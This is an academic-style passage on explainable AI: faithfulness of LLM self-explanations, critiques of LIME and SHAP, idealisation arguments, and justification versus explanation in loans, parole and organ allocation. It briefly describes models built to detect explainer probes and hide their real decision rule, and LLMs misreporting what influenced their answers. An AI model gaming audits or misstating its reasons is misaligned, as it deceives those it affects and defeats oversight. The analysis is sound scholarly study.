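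| Order | Text the reasons can draw on | Internal results they can draw on | Can they affect the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then reasons | The file and the answer | Those from reading the file and choosing the answer | No |
| Reasons first, then answer | The file and the reasons written so far | Those from reading the file, which may already favour one answer | Yes |
| "Why?" in a new turn | The conversation so far, including the answer | The same ones, stored or recalculated, if the text and the model are unchanged | No, though they may affect a revised answer |

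When a model gives its answer first, the reasons that follow have to fit that answer. Suppose a bank's model gives "Refused" a probability of 60 per cent and "Approved" 40 per cent, then chooses between them at random according to those probabilities. If the bank ran the same file twice, it might get one refusal and one approval, each with fluent reasons. The reasons for refusal might include the applicant's debts, and the reasons for approval her steady job. The random choice was part of the cause of each decision, but a model would rarely mention it, because the human explanations it learned from seldom involve one.

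Writing the reasons first, as in a chain of thought, doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on them. The network processes the whole file before it writes the first reason. If the postcode has made refusal more likely, the network may write reasons that support refusing, or it may write a balanced discussion and refuse anyway.

When a user asks "why?" in a new turn, the software either reuses stored intermediate results from the decision or has the network process the conversation again, which reproduces them almost exactly. These results are lost if the company has since replaced the model, or if somebody pastes only the decision into a new conversation. Some chat systems also remove a model's earlier chain of thought before the next turn, so the model explains its answer without the text that led to it. The wording of the new question can also influence the explanation. Asking "Was it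 my debts?" makes the reply likely to discuss debts, whatever caused the refusal.

Sarkar (2024) calls self-explanations "exoplanations", because they lie outside the output they are meant to explain and have no more access to what produced it than the output itself has. This is right about the text but a little too strong about the mechanism, because the intermediate results give a language model a possible route to its own decision that the Frogger network lacked. The route is narrow, since a result that emerges in a late layer becomes available to later fragments only at about the same depth, with few layers left to turn it into words. How much a model uses this route is an open question.

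Ordinary training does not require a model to base its stated reasons on the calculation that produced its decision. The model first learns to predict texts that people wrote, and the reasons in those texts are reasons for human decisions. Later stages reward replies that human raters or automatic checks score highly. A rater who reads "Your debts are too high" sees the file and the reply, but not the calculation, so the reply earns the same reward even if the decision depended on the postcode. The stated reason may still be faithful, for instance when the feature that caused the decision is also the most natural one to mention. Rewarding faithfulness itself would require comparing the stated reason with a measurement of what influenced the decision, as some researchers have since tried to do.

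## The view that only the actual cause explains a decision

If a reply would have been the same whatever caused the decision, some critics deny that it explains the decision at all. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation of a decision says why it came about.
2. A post-hoc method computes something other than the process that made the decision. LIME, for instance, fits a straight line to a model's scores.
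3. Many accounts can fit the same decision without naming what produced it.
4. So the fit between a post-hoc account and the decision is no evidence that the account names the cause.

On this view, a bank that has checked only whether an explanation fits its decision doesn't know why it refused the applicant, and should not tell her that it does.

### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) puts the point more strongly in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, where she argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". By a black box she means a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. A surrogate model that reproduced everything the black box computes would be the same model, and nobody would need both. So the two must differ somewhere. If they agree in 90 per cent of cases, the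 surrogate is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and a user cannot know whether her case is among them.

The argument that explanations given afterwards "must be wrong" applies only to a surrogate that stands in for the whole model. A statement such as "You would have got the loan with a different postcode" may be exactly true even though it doesn't reproduce the model.

Rudin's other, better argument is that even a surrogate that matches nearly every decision may use different features from the original model. Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone from one district and approves everyone else. Of 100 past applicants, 40 live in that district, and 36 of those 40 have heavy debts. Nobody outside the district has heavy debts. The rule "refuse people with heavy debts" then reproduces 96 of the 100 decisions, although the model does not use information about debts.

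Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to the scores, found that race contributed to it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. The formula included age and criminal history, but only as linear effects. If their actual effects are curved, race can appear to affect the score even if COMPAS ignores it, because race is correlated with both. Rudin argues that ProPublica's formula could not show that COMPAS depends on race, though she doesn't claim to know that it ignores race. She would call such results "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

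### The clerk and the orange shirt

The philosopher Boris Babic illustrated the same complaint in a 2022 talk, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*. In his example, a judge denies a prisoner parole, and the court clerk says it was because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt.

*The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) gives a subtler version. The clerk looks for a pattern in the morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. This prisoner had not, so the clerk gives that as the reason. If everyone who got parole had also worn a blue T-shirt, that pattern would have fitted just as well, and people would dismiss the T-shirt explanation only because they already know something about judges. The diploma explanation is more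 dangerous because it sounds sensible. The prisoner may spend a year earning a diploma and be refused again, and lawyers who want to challenge the judge may attack a ground she never relied on. Babic and Cohen call such accounts "fool's gold". They would prefer the clerk to admit to not knowing the judge's reason, and to add at most that the missing diploma would be one defensible ground for the decision.

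Their example of two navy pilots shows why the actual reason matters so much to them. One pilot follows another closely and has to anticipate when the leader will slow down. The leader slows down because of thick cloud, but says it was because the gap between the planes had grown too large. Both are good reasons to slow down. But the next time they meet thick cloud, the follower will not expect the leader to slow down, and they may crash.

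The comparison with the clerk is inaccurate in one respect. The clerk can only look at decisions that the judge has already made, whereas LIME changes the inputs and runs the model again. That is like putting the same prisoner in a different shirt and repeating the hearing. If the shirt does not affect the score, its coefficient comes out close to zero. Babic and Cohen say that an explaining algorithm cannot distinguish the diploma from the T-shirt. This is true of a surrogate fitted only to past decisions, like ProPublica's, but not in general of a method that can vary one feature at a time. The last step of the critics' argument is therefore too strong, because agreement across well-chosen reruns can be good evidence about a decision's cause, even though agreement with one decision is very weak evidence.

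The same point applies to Langley's standard for a legitimate account, which must give "genuine insights into why the agent took its actions". The standard seems right, and it isn't impossibly strict, since Langley allows that people's reports of their own decisions are useful although seldom perfect. But he infers from it that agents must make their decisions transparently, which doesn't follow. The bank's employee gained a genuine insight into the refusal by rerunning the application, without the system becoming any more transparent.

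### Outputs like any other

Sarkar (2024) makes a related case against self-explanations in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. He argues that a real explanation would draw on the training data, weights or internal activity that produced the answer. If the model has no access to these when it writes its reasons, the reasons cannot reflect them and have no special link to the answer. Sarkar thinks even "rationalisation" is too generous a word, because it implies some introspection, and the model has only produced text that looks like a justification.

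He gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check whether one of the cases was real by asking ChatGPT, which replied that it was.

Sarkar's argument depends on the model having no access to what produced its answer, but stored intermediate results may give it partial access. Even without any access, an explanation that is "an output like any other" could still be informative, since a language model's correct answers to sums come from the same process as its inventions. The test is whether the stated reason changes when the cause changes. If a model mentioned the postcode in all the cases that the postcode had decided, and in no others, its statements would be informative however it arrived at them. Researchers can test for this, and Sarkar cites experiments in which models misreported what had influenced their answers.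 Those experiments support his conclusion better than his argument about how models generate text does.

The critics also disagree about where an account should come from. Sarkar objects to accounts that are more output from the model that made the decision, but counts LIME and SHAP as true explanations because they derive from the model's actual behaviour. Rudin rejects such methods because they build a second model, separate from the one that decided. An account can be accurate or inaccurate whether it comes from the same model or a different one.

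Sarkar proposes that when a user asks a chat system for an explanation, it should state that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer, labelled as arguments. He also favours tools that help users check the answer, such as links to sources. If a model has written a spreadsheet formula, the user mostly needs to know what the formula does, and an account of how the network works might only confuse her.

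### Simple models instead of explanations

Rudin's remedy is to avoid black boxes in important decisions and use models that people can follow from the start. Her main example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
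- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The constant λ is the penalty for each extra rule. At λ = 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, this list and COMPAS had similar rates of each kind of error, though COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin calculates that if 1 per cent of entries were mistyped, more than half of all forms that long would contain a mistake. A short list also makes it obvious what the model leaves out. The COMPAS score does not depend on how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

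The list explains its predictions completely, but it doesn't justify them. It predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including one with a single minor offence. Plenty of people would object to that, but they would at least be objecting to the rule the model actually uses.

Rudin rejects the common assumption that simple models are less accurate, at least for data with a modest number of meaningful features such as age or income. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Her team gained much more by using models they could understand, because these exposed faults in the data that they could then correct. Babic and Cohen think simple models are sometimes less accurate. In their invented data on 150 law-school applicants, a straight-line rule makes nine mistakes and a small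 neural network makes six. They still see a great advantage in the simple rule. If a school adds an applicant's test score divided by 100 to half her grade average and admits everyone above 3.5, someone with an average of 3.6 can work out that she needs more than 170 on the test. Even a rule of this kind would be no use to her if it had 10,000 inputs.

Babic and Cohen also use simple models to answer the objection that human judges can't reliably report their own motivating reasons either. They agree that judges can't, and say that nobody should demand the impossible of them. But they argue that people can fairly expect more of an algorithm, because the factors in a simple formula are the causes of its decisions. This is convincing for a short formula, but the demand may be as impossible for a large neural network to meet as it is for a judge. In that case, the argument supports choosing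 a different model where there is one.

Babic and colleagues warn that in some cases there may be no simple model as accurate as a complex one. Images and text may be such cases, because a single pixel means almost nothing and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it, so a short list of rules about individual pixels or words is of little use. Rudin is more hopeful and reports that designers can build some kinds of interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy. She is surely right that the usual substitute, highlighting the parts of a picture that most affected a label, is poor. In her example, the highlighted areas for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are nearly the same. They show which part of the picture the network used, but not how it used it.

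Rudin would consider forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. Babic and Cohen oppose a general ban but tentatively accept a ban where democratic freedoms or fair procedure are at stake.

### Neurons as reasons

When no simple model is adequate, the remaining option is to base the explanation on the network's own workings. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, propose doing this by treating each neuron, or unit of the network, as a reason for or against propositions such as "this image shows a 3".

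They run the network on a sample of inputs and record the neuron's activation, which is its output, for each one. This list of numbers is the neuron's reasons vector. A proposition, for their purposes, is the set of inputs for which it is true. Suppose the sample consists of four loan files, of which the first two come from a poorer district, and a neuron's activations are 2, 1, 0 and −1. Its strength as a reason for "this applicant lives in the poorer district" is calculated like this:

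1. Give the four files equal probability, so the odds that the applicant lives in the poorer district are 1 to 1.
2. Weight each file by the number e (about 2.72) raised to the power of the activation. The weights are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37.
3. Add up the weights on each side. The new odds are 10.11 to 1.37, or about 7.4 to 1.
4. Divide the new odds by the old ones, take the natural logarithm and halve it. The strength is 1.

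A negative result would make the neuron a reason against the proposition. For a group of neurons, they add the vectors together.

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested whether these reasons affect the output by changing the activations. They trained LeNet, a classic network for recognising handwritten digits, and computed the vectors from 1,024 images. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit and replaced each activation with the neuron's average minus three times its current value. For every digit except 1, the network then always gave a different answer. This is a fairly easy test to pass, since such a large change might make the answer wrong whichever neurons were altered. Producing a particular wrong answer is harder. To try this, they used images of other digits and altered the 20 neurons that most favoured a chosen digit.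 For seven of the ten digits, the network switched to the chosen digit about 60 per cent of the time.

They also tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Changing ten of the 896 values in its last layer reversed 97.9 per cent of its correct "positive" answers, and a similar change reversed 98.6 per cent of its correct "negative" ones.

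This is direct evidence that the chosen neurons affect the answer, but weaker evidence about why the model gave that answer, because the last layer comes just before the output. If an engineer found the neurons that favour refusal immediately before a model writes "Refused", the loan applicant still wouldn't know whether her postcode or her debts had activated them. She couldn't tell from the vectors alone either. If the two applicants from the poorer district are also the only two with heavy debts, both propositions pick out the same files, and the neuron supports them equally. A more varied sample would separate the two propositions. The clerk had the same problem with the diploma and the T-shirt.

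### Too many causes to list

Even this small language model has 24 layers of 896 values, so it has 21,504 reasons vectors for a single position in the text. Hornischer and Leitgeb leave open whether anyone can condense such a network of reasons into one that people could understand. For a large model, a complete causal account would have to cover billions of weights and their interactions, and nobody could follow it. Rudin herself relies on the estimate that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, and Langley wants an agent to give no more detail than the question requires.

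So anyone who holds this view has to allow some selection, and can insist only that what remains is true of the process. SHRDLU met that condition easily, because its record already consisted of goals that a person could understand, and could be shortened by leaving some out. A neural network has no such record, so somebody first has to group thousands of values under a word like "debts", which may not match any of them exactly. The result is an approximation even before it is shortened, and Rudin objected to surrogates because they only approximate the model.

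## The view that a simplified account can still explain

Scientists often explain things with models that they know to be inaccurate. In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher used this fact to defend post-hoc methods such as LIME, which fits a simple formula to a complex model's scores, against critics such as Rudin and Babic. He calls their case the rationalization objection and states it roughly as follows:

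1. The surrogate computes something different from what the original model computes.
2. The surrogate sometimes gives a different answer from the original model.
3. A surrogate of which both these things are true probably gives nobody a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher grants the first two premises. He agrees with Rudin that a perfect surrogate would make the original unnecessary. But he rejects the third premise, because the same reasoning would condemn much successful science.

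### The ideal gas law

His main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a quantity n of gas (R is a constant). The law treats the molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another, which is not true of any real molecules. Philosophers call such a deliberate misrepresentation an idealisation.

The van der Waals equation is longer than the ideal gas law because it allows for the molecules' size and attraction, so comparing the two shows roughly how much error the idealisation introduces. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, the two pressures differ by less than half a per cent. In a one-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 11 per cent higher than the van der Waals equation does, and in a 0.2-litre container it gives nearly twice as much. Where the ideal gas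 law works, it also makes clear that the forces between molecules hardly matter, which the longer equation obscures.

According to Fleisher, someone understands why a thing happened if she accepts and can use an explanation that describes the relevant causal patterns. A student who knows the ideal gas law can work out how heating a sealed container will change the pressure, although her picture of the molecules is false. Similarly, a loan applicant could use LIME's output to work out how a slightly higher income would have changed her score, although the bank's model does not simply add up its inputs. LIME lets the user ignore unimportant features by giving them a weight of zero, much as the gas law treats the forces between molecules as zero.

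Some scientific models even leave out factors that matter. Vampire bats share blood with neighbours that have failed to feed, and biologists explain how this behaviour could have evolved with a model that treats it as a repeated game in which bats that share benefit in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect how real bats evolve, but leaving them out makes the benefit of sharing easier to see. Fleisher compares this with LIME's restriction to small changes. Knowing that a slightly higher income would have helped is more useful to an applicant than knowing that entirely different finances would have.

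This defeats the claim that a surrogate cannot explain a model because it is simpler than the model. It does not show that any particular surrogate explains anything, and Fleisher accepts that successful uses may still be rare.

### When a simplification is acceptable

*SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) describes a simplification that, unlike the ideal gas law, went wrong. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to five kilometres, while letting nitrogen from farms travel much further. This overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later dropped the limit.

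Both models contain falsehoods, but the forces between molecules barely affect the pressure of a thin gas, while the distance that traffic pollution travels makes a large difference to how much of the problem comes from traffic. So a simplified account is acceptable if it includes the factors that matter to the question and if people know when it holds, as physicists know not to rely on the ideal gas law at high pressure.

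A surrogate that attributes the applicant's refusal to her debts and omits her postcode is unacceptable, because a different postcode would have reversed the decision. If it names the postcode, it may be fine to leave out thousands of small interactions between other inputs. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) likewise treats omissions as a fault only if they lead people to change the wrong thing. A driver who says that the engine died because she forgot to press the clutch leaves out nearly all the physics and chemistry, but she knows what to do next time. Fleisher would also condemn omitting the postcode, since he holds that if a bank cites low income to justify a refusal, low income must be what caused it.

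Sullivan discusses the philosopher Michael Strevens's test of whether an account has captured what matters. The tester removes the features that the account treats as irrelevant and checks that the decision stays the same. If X is the full set of features, b the model and Y any selection of the supposedly irrelevant features, then b(X − Y) must equal b(X).

Testing whether features are irrelevant requires removing them in combination as well as one at a time. Suppose a bank requires either savings or a guarantor, and it approves someone who has both. Removing either one alone doesn't change the decision, but removing both reverses it, so an account that dismissed both as irrelevant would be wrong. With 20 supposedly irrelevant features, there are more than a million combinations to try. Most models also cannot run with a feature missing, so the tester has to substitute another value, and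 the choice of value can affect the result.

Sullivan knew of no experiment that had tested LIME or SHAP in this way, and doubts that they would pass reliably. In one comparison of explanation methods, the best agreed with the original model close to 85 per cent of the time, and LIME often did worse. Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows what these methods aim to do, but not that they do it. This objection seems right, and it means that experiments could settle what had been a dispute about principle.

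The bat model would fail the same test because it leaves out things that make a difference. That is tolerable when the question is how sharing could have evolved at all, but someone who asks what decided her own case needs an explanation that meets the stricter standard.

### Explaining a machine by its beliefs and aims

A simplified account can use the everyday language of beliefs and aims instead of a formula. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that this language is often enough for judging whether a machine's decision was justified. People explain official decisions this way. They might say that a judge gave a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful and she wanted to rehabilitate him, without needing to know what happened in her brain.

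Zerilli builds on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who recommended treating a system as a rational agent whenever that makes its behaviour easier to predict. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict its moves better by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win than by thinking about its circuits. Zerilli claims only that something in a machine can play the same part as beliefs in predicting what it does, not that machines literally have beliefs. In a trained network, the "beliefs" are the facts it receives about a case and the generalisations it has learned. Zerilli admits that the network's "aim" is usually trivial, such as assigning a risk score.

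In one well-known case, LIME showed that a network for telling wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background. Zerilli restates this as the beliefs that snow indicates a wolf and that the picture contained snow. This very short restatement is enough to show that the decision was unjustified. Zerilli says an explanation should be brief enough for the person affected to understand, and should predict the system's decisions much better than chance, including on new cases. It does not have to describe the system's internal steps.

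Whether these conditions are strict enough depends on which cases are used to check the predictions. In the earlier example of a bank that refuses everyone from one district, the "belief" that people with heavy debts are bad risks would predict 96 of 100 past decisions, although the model doesn't use debts. Zerilli recognises this danger and discusses an explanation that cites race when the model instead uses age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. Zerilli calls this explanation misleading "in some measure" but still valuable, as long as it predicts the scores. It may be valuable to a researcher looking for discrimination, but it is much less valuable to someone who wants to know what to change, because its predictions go wrong as soon as one of the correlated features changes without the other.

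*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) objects to using the word "reasons" for what these systems do. Giving someone's reasons, it argues, assumes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and one must also be able to answer further questions about why that decision-maker thought the decision right. Black boxes do not meet these conditions, so the paper prefers to speak of causes and warns that talk of reasons may lead users to rely on a system too much. This is a good objection to the wording of a bank's letter, since an applicant who reads that the system "believed" her debts were too high may expect it to listen to her reply. But it does not affect most of Zerilli's proposal, because a causal statement such as "snow in the picture led to the label" is as brief as one about beliefs and predicts just as well.

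### Doctors and scientists can check

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that these accounts help doctors even though they do not replicate a system's reasoning. They cite an experiment in which radiologists used an AI system to look for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw which parts of the image had supposedly influenced the system most. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations made people better at predicting how a change in a model's input would affect its output, which Hatherley and colleagues count as a degree of causal understanding.

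The gain in accuracy is evidence that the accounts are useful, but not that they are true. Jacovi and Goldberg's invented system also improved its users' decisions, even though its highlighted words were all false. The study of prediction is better evidence for Fleisher's view because it concerns what people could work out about the model. Doctors are also unusually well placed to benefit from an imperfect account. A radiologist can look at the X-ray herself, sees many cases, and may later find out which patients had a lesion.

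Hatherley and colleagues concede that explanations in some other studies made people defer more to a system or perform worse with it. They propose combining explanations with information about the system's reliability, its training data and the people who built it. They also recognise the problem with giving a good reason that was not the real one. In their example, a manager rejects an improvement to an organisation's technical systems and cites the budget, but is really worried about how the change would affect the manager's own role. The budget may be a good justification for the decision, but finding the money would not change it.

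In *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Oh (2024) argues that a simplified explanation is acceptable in science provided that researchers state its limits and test what it suggests. Oh gives the example of a type 2 diabetes study in which researchers trained networks on images of pancreas tissue and used post-hoc methods to see which parts the networks relied on. The best network relied on nerve tissue and on cells other than the insulin-producing ones usually regarded as central to the disease. The images also drew attention to fat cells. The researchers then measured how far fat cells lay from the pancreas's clusters of hormone-producing cells, and found the distance significantly shorter in people with diabetes, after accounting for age, sex and body mass index. The post-hoc methods suggested where to look, but the measurement supports the finding. *Put it to the Test* (2025) likewise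 argues that such methods can give scientific understanding, but that their output should be testable. Oh admits that nobody has yet made the requirement to state limits measurable.

Oh has since become more cautious. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model would not show how the world works. Testing accuracy means comparing the model's predictions with outcomes, and testing faithfulness means comparing the explanation with the model. Neither test examines what caused the outcomes. For example, in a case Zerilli mentions, a system found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because hospitals treat them more aggressively. "This patient is at lower risk because she has asthma" could be a faithful account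 of such a system's prediction, but a doctor who concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia would be badly wrong.

This limits what doctors and scientists may conclude from a surrogate, but it does not undermine Fleisher's argument, because the loan applicant is asking about the bank's model, not about why people fail to repay loans.

### The applicant cannot check

Scientists learned the limits of the ideal gas law by measuring gases, but a refused applicant has only one decision and one account of it, and she cannot run the bank's model again. Sceptics ask how anyone can know that a surrogate is right about the original. Fleisher answers that people should judge it as they judge other scientific models, for instance by whether its predictions succeed. The bank can do this more easily than most scientists, because it can rerun an application with one detail changed as often as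 it likes. The applicant's inability to test the surrogate does not show that it cannot explain her refusal, but somebody else has to test it and tell her when it holds. Otherwise she has little reason to believe the account, even if it is true.

The applicant also lacks the knowledge to see where the simplified account is false. Sullivan points out that the ideal gas law succeeds largely because its users know enough physics to recognise the idealisation. A physicist knows that the attraction between molecules, which the law sets to zero, is not literally zero, but an applicant who sees a zero beside her postcode cannot tell whether it is a harmless simplification or a serious error. Fleisher accepts in *Idealization and Explainable AI*, a conference abstract, that an idealisation has to suit its audience. A language model's self-explanation is even harder to trust on these terms, because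 nobody knows how often it agrees with the model's decisions unless somebody has measured it.

### Conflicting accounts of one decision

Krishna and colleagues showed in 2022 that different explanation methods often give conflicting explanations of the same decision. In *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization* (2023), Fleisher calls this one of the biggest problems for such methods.

Some of the conflicts are only apparent. In the earlier loan example, income and years in the job seemed important or irrelevant depending on how much LIME's copies differed from the real application. Small changes to both would not have changed the refusal, but an extra 10,000 in income would have got the applicant the loan. As with the gas law, the conflict goes away once each account includes the range over which it holds.

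Other conflicts arise because LIME and SHAP measure different things, and no experiment could show that either is a feature's real importance. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) argues that the assumptions behind such methods go beyond ordinary scientific simplification and are as significant as a change of paradigm. That may be too strong, since what an applicant wants to know often settles which method suits her. But the argument does rule out presenting one method's ranking of features as *the* explanation of a decision.

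Disagreement does the most damage when the organisation that made the decision also chooses the account. A bank could try several methods and send out the result that looks best, which Sullivan calls explanation hacking. It could also design its model to mislead the methods. In 2020 Slack and colleagues built models for which LIME and SHAP failed to reveal the most important feature. These methods feed a model altered copies that often look unlike real cases, so the model can detect the copies and apply a harmless rule to them while applying a different rule to real people. Agreement between the surrogate and the model on those copies would then be no evidence of why anyone was refused.

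Even when an account comes straight from rerunning the model, the bank can choose which reasons to include. If either a different postcode or a much higher income would have reversed the refusal, the bank could mention only the income, and the applicant would never learn that she had grounds for complaint.

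## The view that people are owed a justification instead

The bank would face fewer of these problems if it stopped claiming to know what caused the refusal and told the applicant why it was right to refuse her. Babic and colleagues recommend something like this for models that are too complex to follow. They think that the people whom automated decisions affect have a right to a justification, not to an explanation, and that a reliable and justifiable system deserves trust even if nobody can explain it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

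1. Someone who asks for an explanation expects the motivating reason.
2. Methods such as LIME and SHAP promise that reason but don't supply it.
3. A justification needs only normative reasons, and a consideration can count in favour of a decision whether or not anyone acted on it.
4. So it is no defect in a justification that somebody wrote it after the decision.

To support the third step, they imagine a judge who has to decide whether "navigable waters", a phrase in the US Clean Water Act, includes wetlands. She may privately want to protect wetlands, but that doesn't make her argument that they connect to rivers, or that boats once used them, any better or worse.

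The second step repeats their "fool's gold" criticism, which is too strong for methods that rerun the model with altered inputs, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if the bank could explain every refusal perfectly, the applicant might still want to know whether hers was defensible, and a list of causes would not settle that. Babic and colleagues compare her to a parent whose child has thrown a rock at a window. The parent wants to know why the child thought it acceptable to throw the rock, not how he bent down and moved his arm. The comparison supports their view less than they suppose, because the parent is asking what the child himself was thinking, and a good defence composed later by someone else would not answer that.

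Defenders of this view also deny that trust requires understanding. People have taken paracetamol for decades although nobody fully knows how it relieves pain, relying instead on clinical trials and the regulators who assess them. The comparison is a good reason to think that trials can show whether a system works. It is harder to test whether the system treats people fairly, because the researchers first have to agree on what a fair result would be.

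### Tom's place in the queue

The main example is Tom, who needs a kidney and asks why an automated system has put him low in the queue. If the hospital runs LIME and sends him the output, according to Babic and colleagues, he gets no motivating reason and no good normative reason either, because fitting a simple model to a complex one does not identify what matters morally. If the output listed his age as the main factor, Tom would still not know whether age ought to count.

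To justify his place, the hospital would have to compare the likely effects of giving a kidney to him and to other patients: how badly each needs it, how likely the transplant is to succeed, whether each could cope with major surgery, and how many years of good health each would gain. The hospital may also hold that some things, such as race or religion, must never count, whatever the consequences. The network that allocates organs in the United States tries to balance both kinds of consideration.

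Tom could then use these standards to show that a queue is unjustified. In an extreme version of the case, the queue has 100 patients. The first fifty are White, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health. The other fifty are Black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health, and Tom is one of them, in place 57. It is hard to think of an acceptable justification for this order, and people can see that without looking inside the model.

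Babic and colleagues consider the defence that the hospital drew the places at random. A neutral procedure might justify an unequal result, as when a vaccine is scarce and there is no time to choose, though they think it would normally be wrong to allocate organs by lot. But the defence justifies the queue only if the hospital did draw lots. A fair draw would put all fifty White patients ahead of all fifty Black patients about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so Tom would have very good reason to doubt that the hospital drew lots, and he could settle the question only by finding out how it produced the queue. The hospital can defend a good distribution of kidneys whatever produced it, but to defend the procedure it must make a claim about the cause.

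The same thing happens in their example of a flu outbreak, where a hospital treats the sickest patients first and later notices that it turns away Black patients four times as often as White ones. The policy may still be defensible if the White patients really were sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's tests often miss illness in Black patients. Babic and colleagues say the verdict depends on why the imbalance arose, so somebody has to explain the pattern before anyone can justify the policy. Explaining the pattern is less demanding than explaining each decision.

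### What an appeal court reviews

Babic and colleagues argue that people already accept justification without explanation, and they use the courts as an example. An American federal appeals court usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact. It checks whether the trial judge made a legal error and whether the reasons in her written opinion are sound, but it doesn't try to discover what motivated her. Even if the appeal judges suspect that she believes the police too readily because she used to be a prosecutor, they review the opinion she wrote. One reason for this practice is that several legal arguments can lead to the same result, and another is that even the judge may not know her real motives.

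The analogy works for judging whether an argument is sound. It is a weaker model for automated decisions, because the trial judge presents the reasons in her opinion as her own. She has also heard both sides, and rules bar her from cases in which she has a personal stake. Those safeguards make it less risky to ignore her motives. The bank's model has produced no opinion for anyone to review. Babic and colleagues acknowledge part of this difference when they note that an appeal reviews an existing justification, whereas Tom is asking for one in the first place.

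### Who should write the justification

A language model could write a justification for every place in the queue within minutes, but Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone should use one for this. They argue that people should decide between competing moral principles, at least at present, because no collection of facts determines which principle is right. A machine might learn what most people think from surveys such as the Moral Machine project, which asked the public whom a self-driving car should save in various accidents. But a majority can be wrong, and slavery would have been wrong even if everyone had approved of it. Babic and colleagues prefer a procedure in which people adjust moral principles and public intuitions to each other until the two fit.

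This is a reason not to let a machine choose the principles, but a much weaker reason not to let it apply principles that people have chosen, as the care robot did with clauses derived from ethicists' verdicts. A hospital could decide which factors should affect a patient's place in the queue and have software report how those factors apply to each patient.

If people have to write the justifications, they can't write one for every decision. Babic and colleagues would not expect any for individual trades by a stock-trading program. They think justifications matter most when a decision distributes something scarce, such as medical care. In many cases between these two, they think people could receive a justification if they applied for it.

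Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people subject to a system's decisions see it as carrying out the intentions of the institution behind it, and so want to know what the institution is trying to achieve and whether they agree with it. They use "justification" for an account of the norms and values that guide the use of a system, so most of their proposals concern the system as a whole, not one person's result. They say a justification should set out values instead of mechanisms, include arguments from several sides, invite challenge, and suit the relationship between the institution and the reader.

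Kolářová and Schmude's example is a program the Austrian employment service planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. One sample sheet gives arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm someone. Another lists the ethical principles the employment service said it had followed. They suggest adding a sheet on whether the program met those principles in practice, which a sceptical jobseeker would probably want to read first.

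They also think that knowing an institution's aims can make an unwelcome decision easier to accept. They cite a project in which people affected by a food-donation system chose how much weight it should give to income, travel time and access to food. Participants became more willing to accept decisions that sent the food elsewhere. This is some evidence that openness about values helps people accept decisions, but the participants had also helped set those values, unlike a loan applicant. Experiments that compare justifications with explanations directly are a better test.

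### When a good justification hides a bad cause

A sound justification can conceal what went wrong. The bank can justify refusing the loan applicant by pointing out that her debts exceed its limit, although her postcode caused the refusal. If most people in her district belong to one ethnic minority, the bank may be enforcing its limit against them and waiving it for others. Nothing in the justification is false or badly argued, so she would have to know about the postcode, or about how the bank treated other people, to see that she had been wronged.

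Babic and colleagues know that people can give false justifications, but they argue that requiring one at least forces those in power to commit to a statement that others can criticise. They also hold that an account is a worse justification to the extent that it misleads. Their best defence is that they would also examine outcomes across a whole group, as in Tom's queue, because a bank that waives its limit for richer districts will usually leave a pattern in its records.

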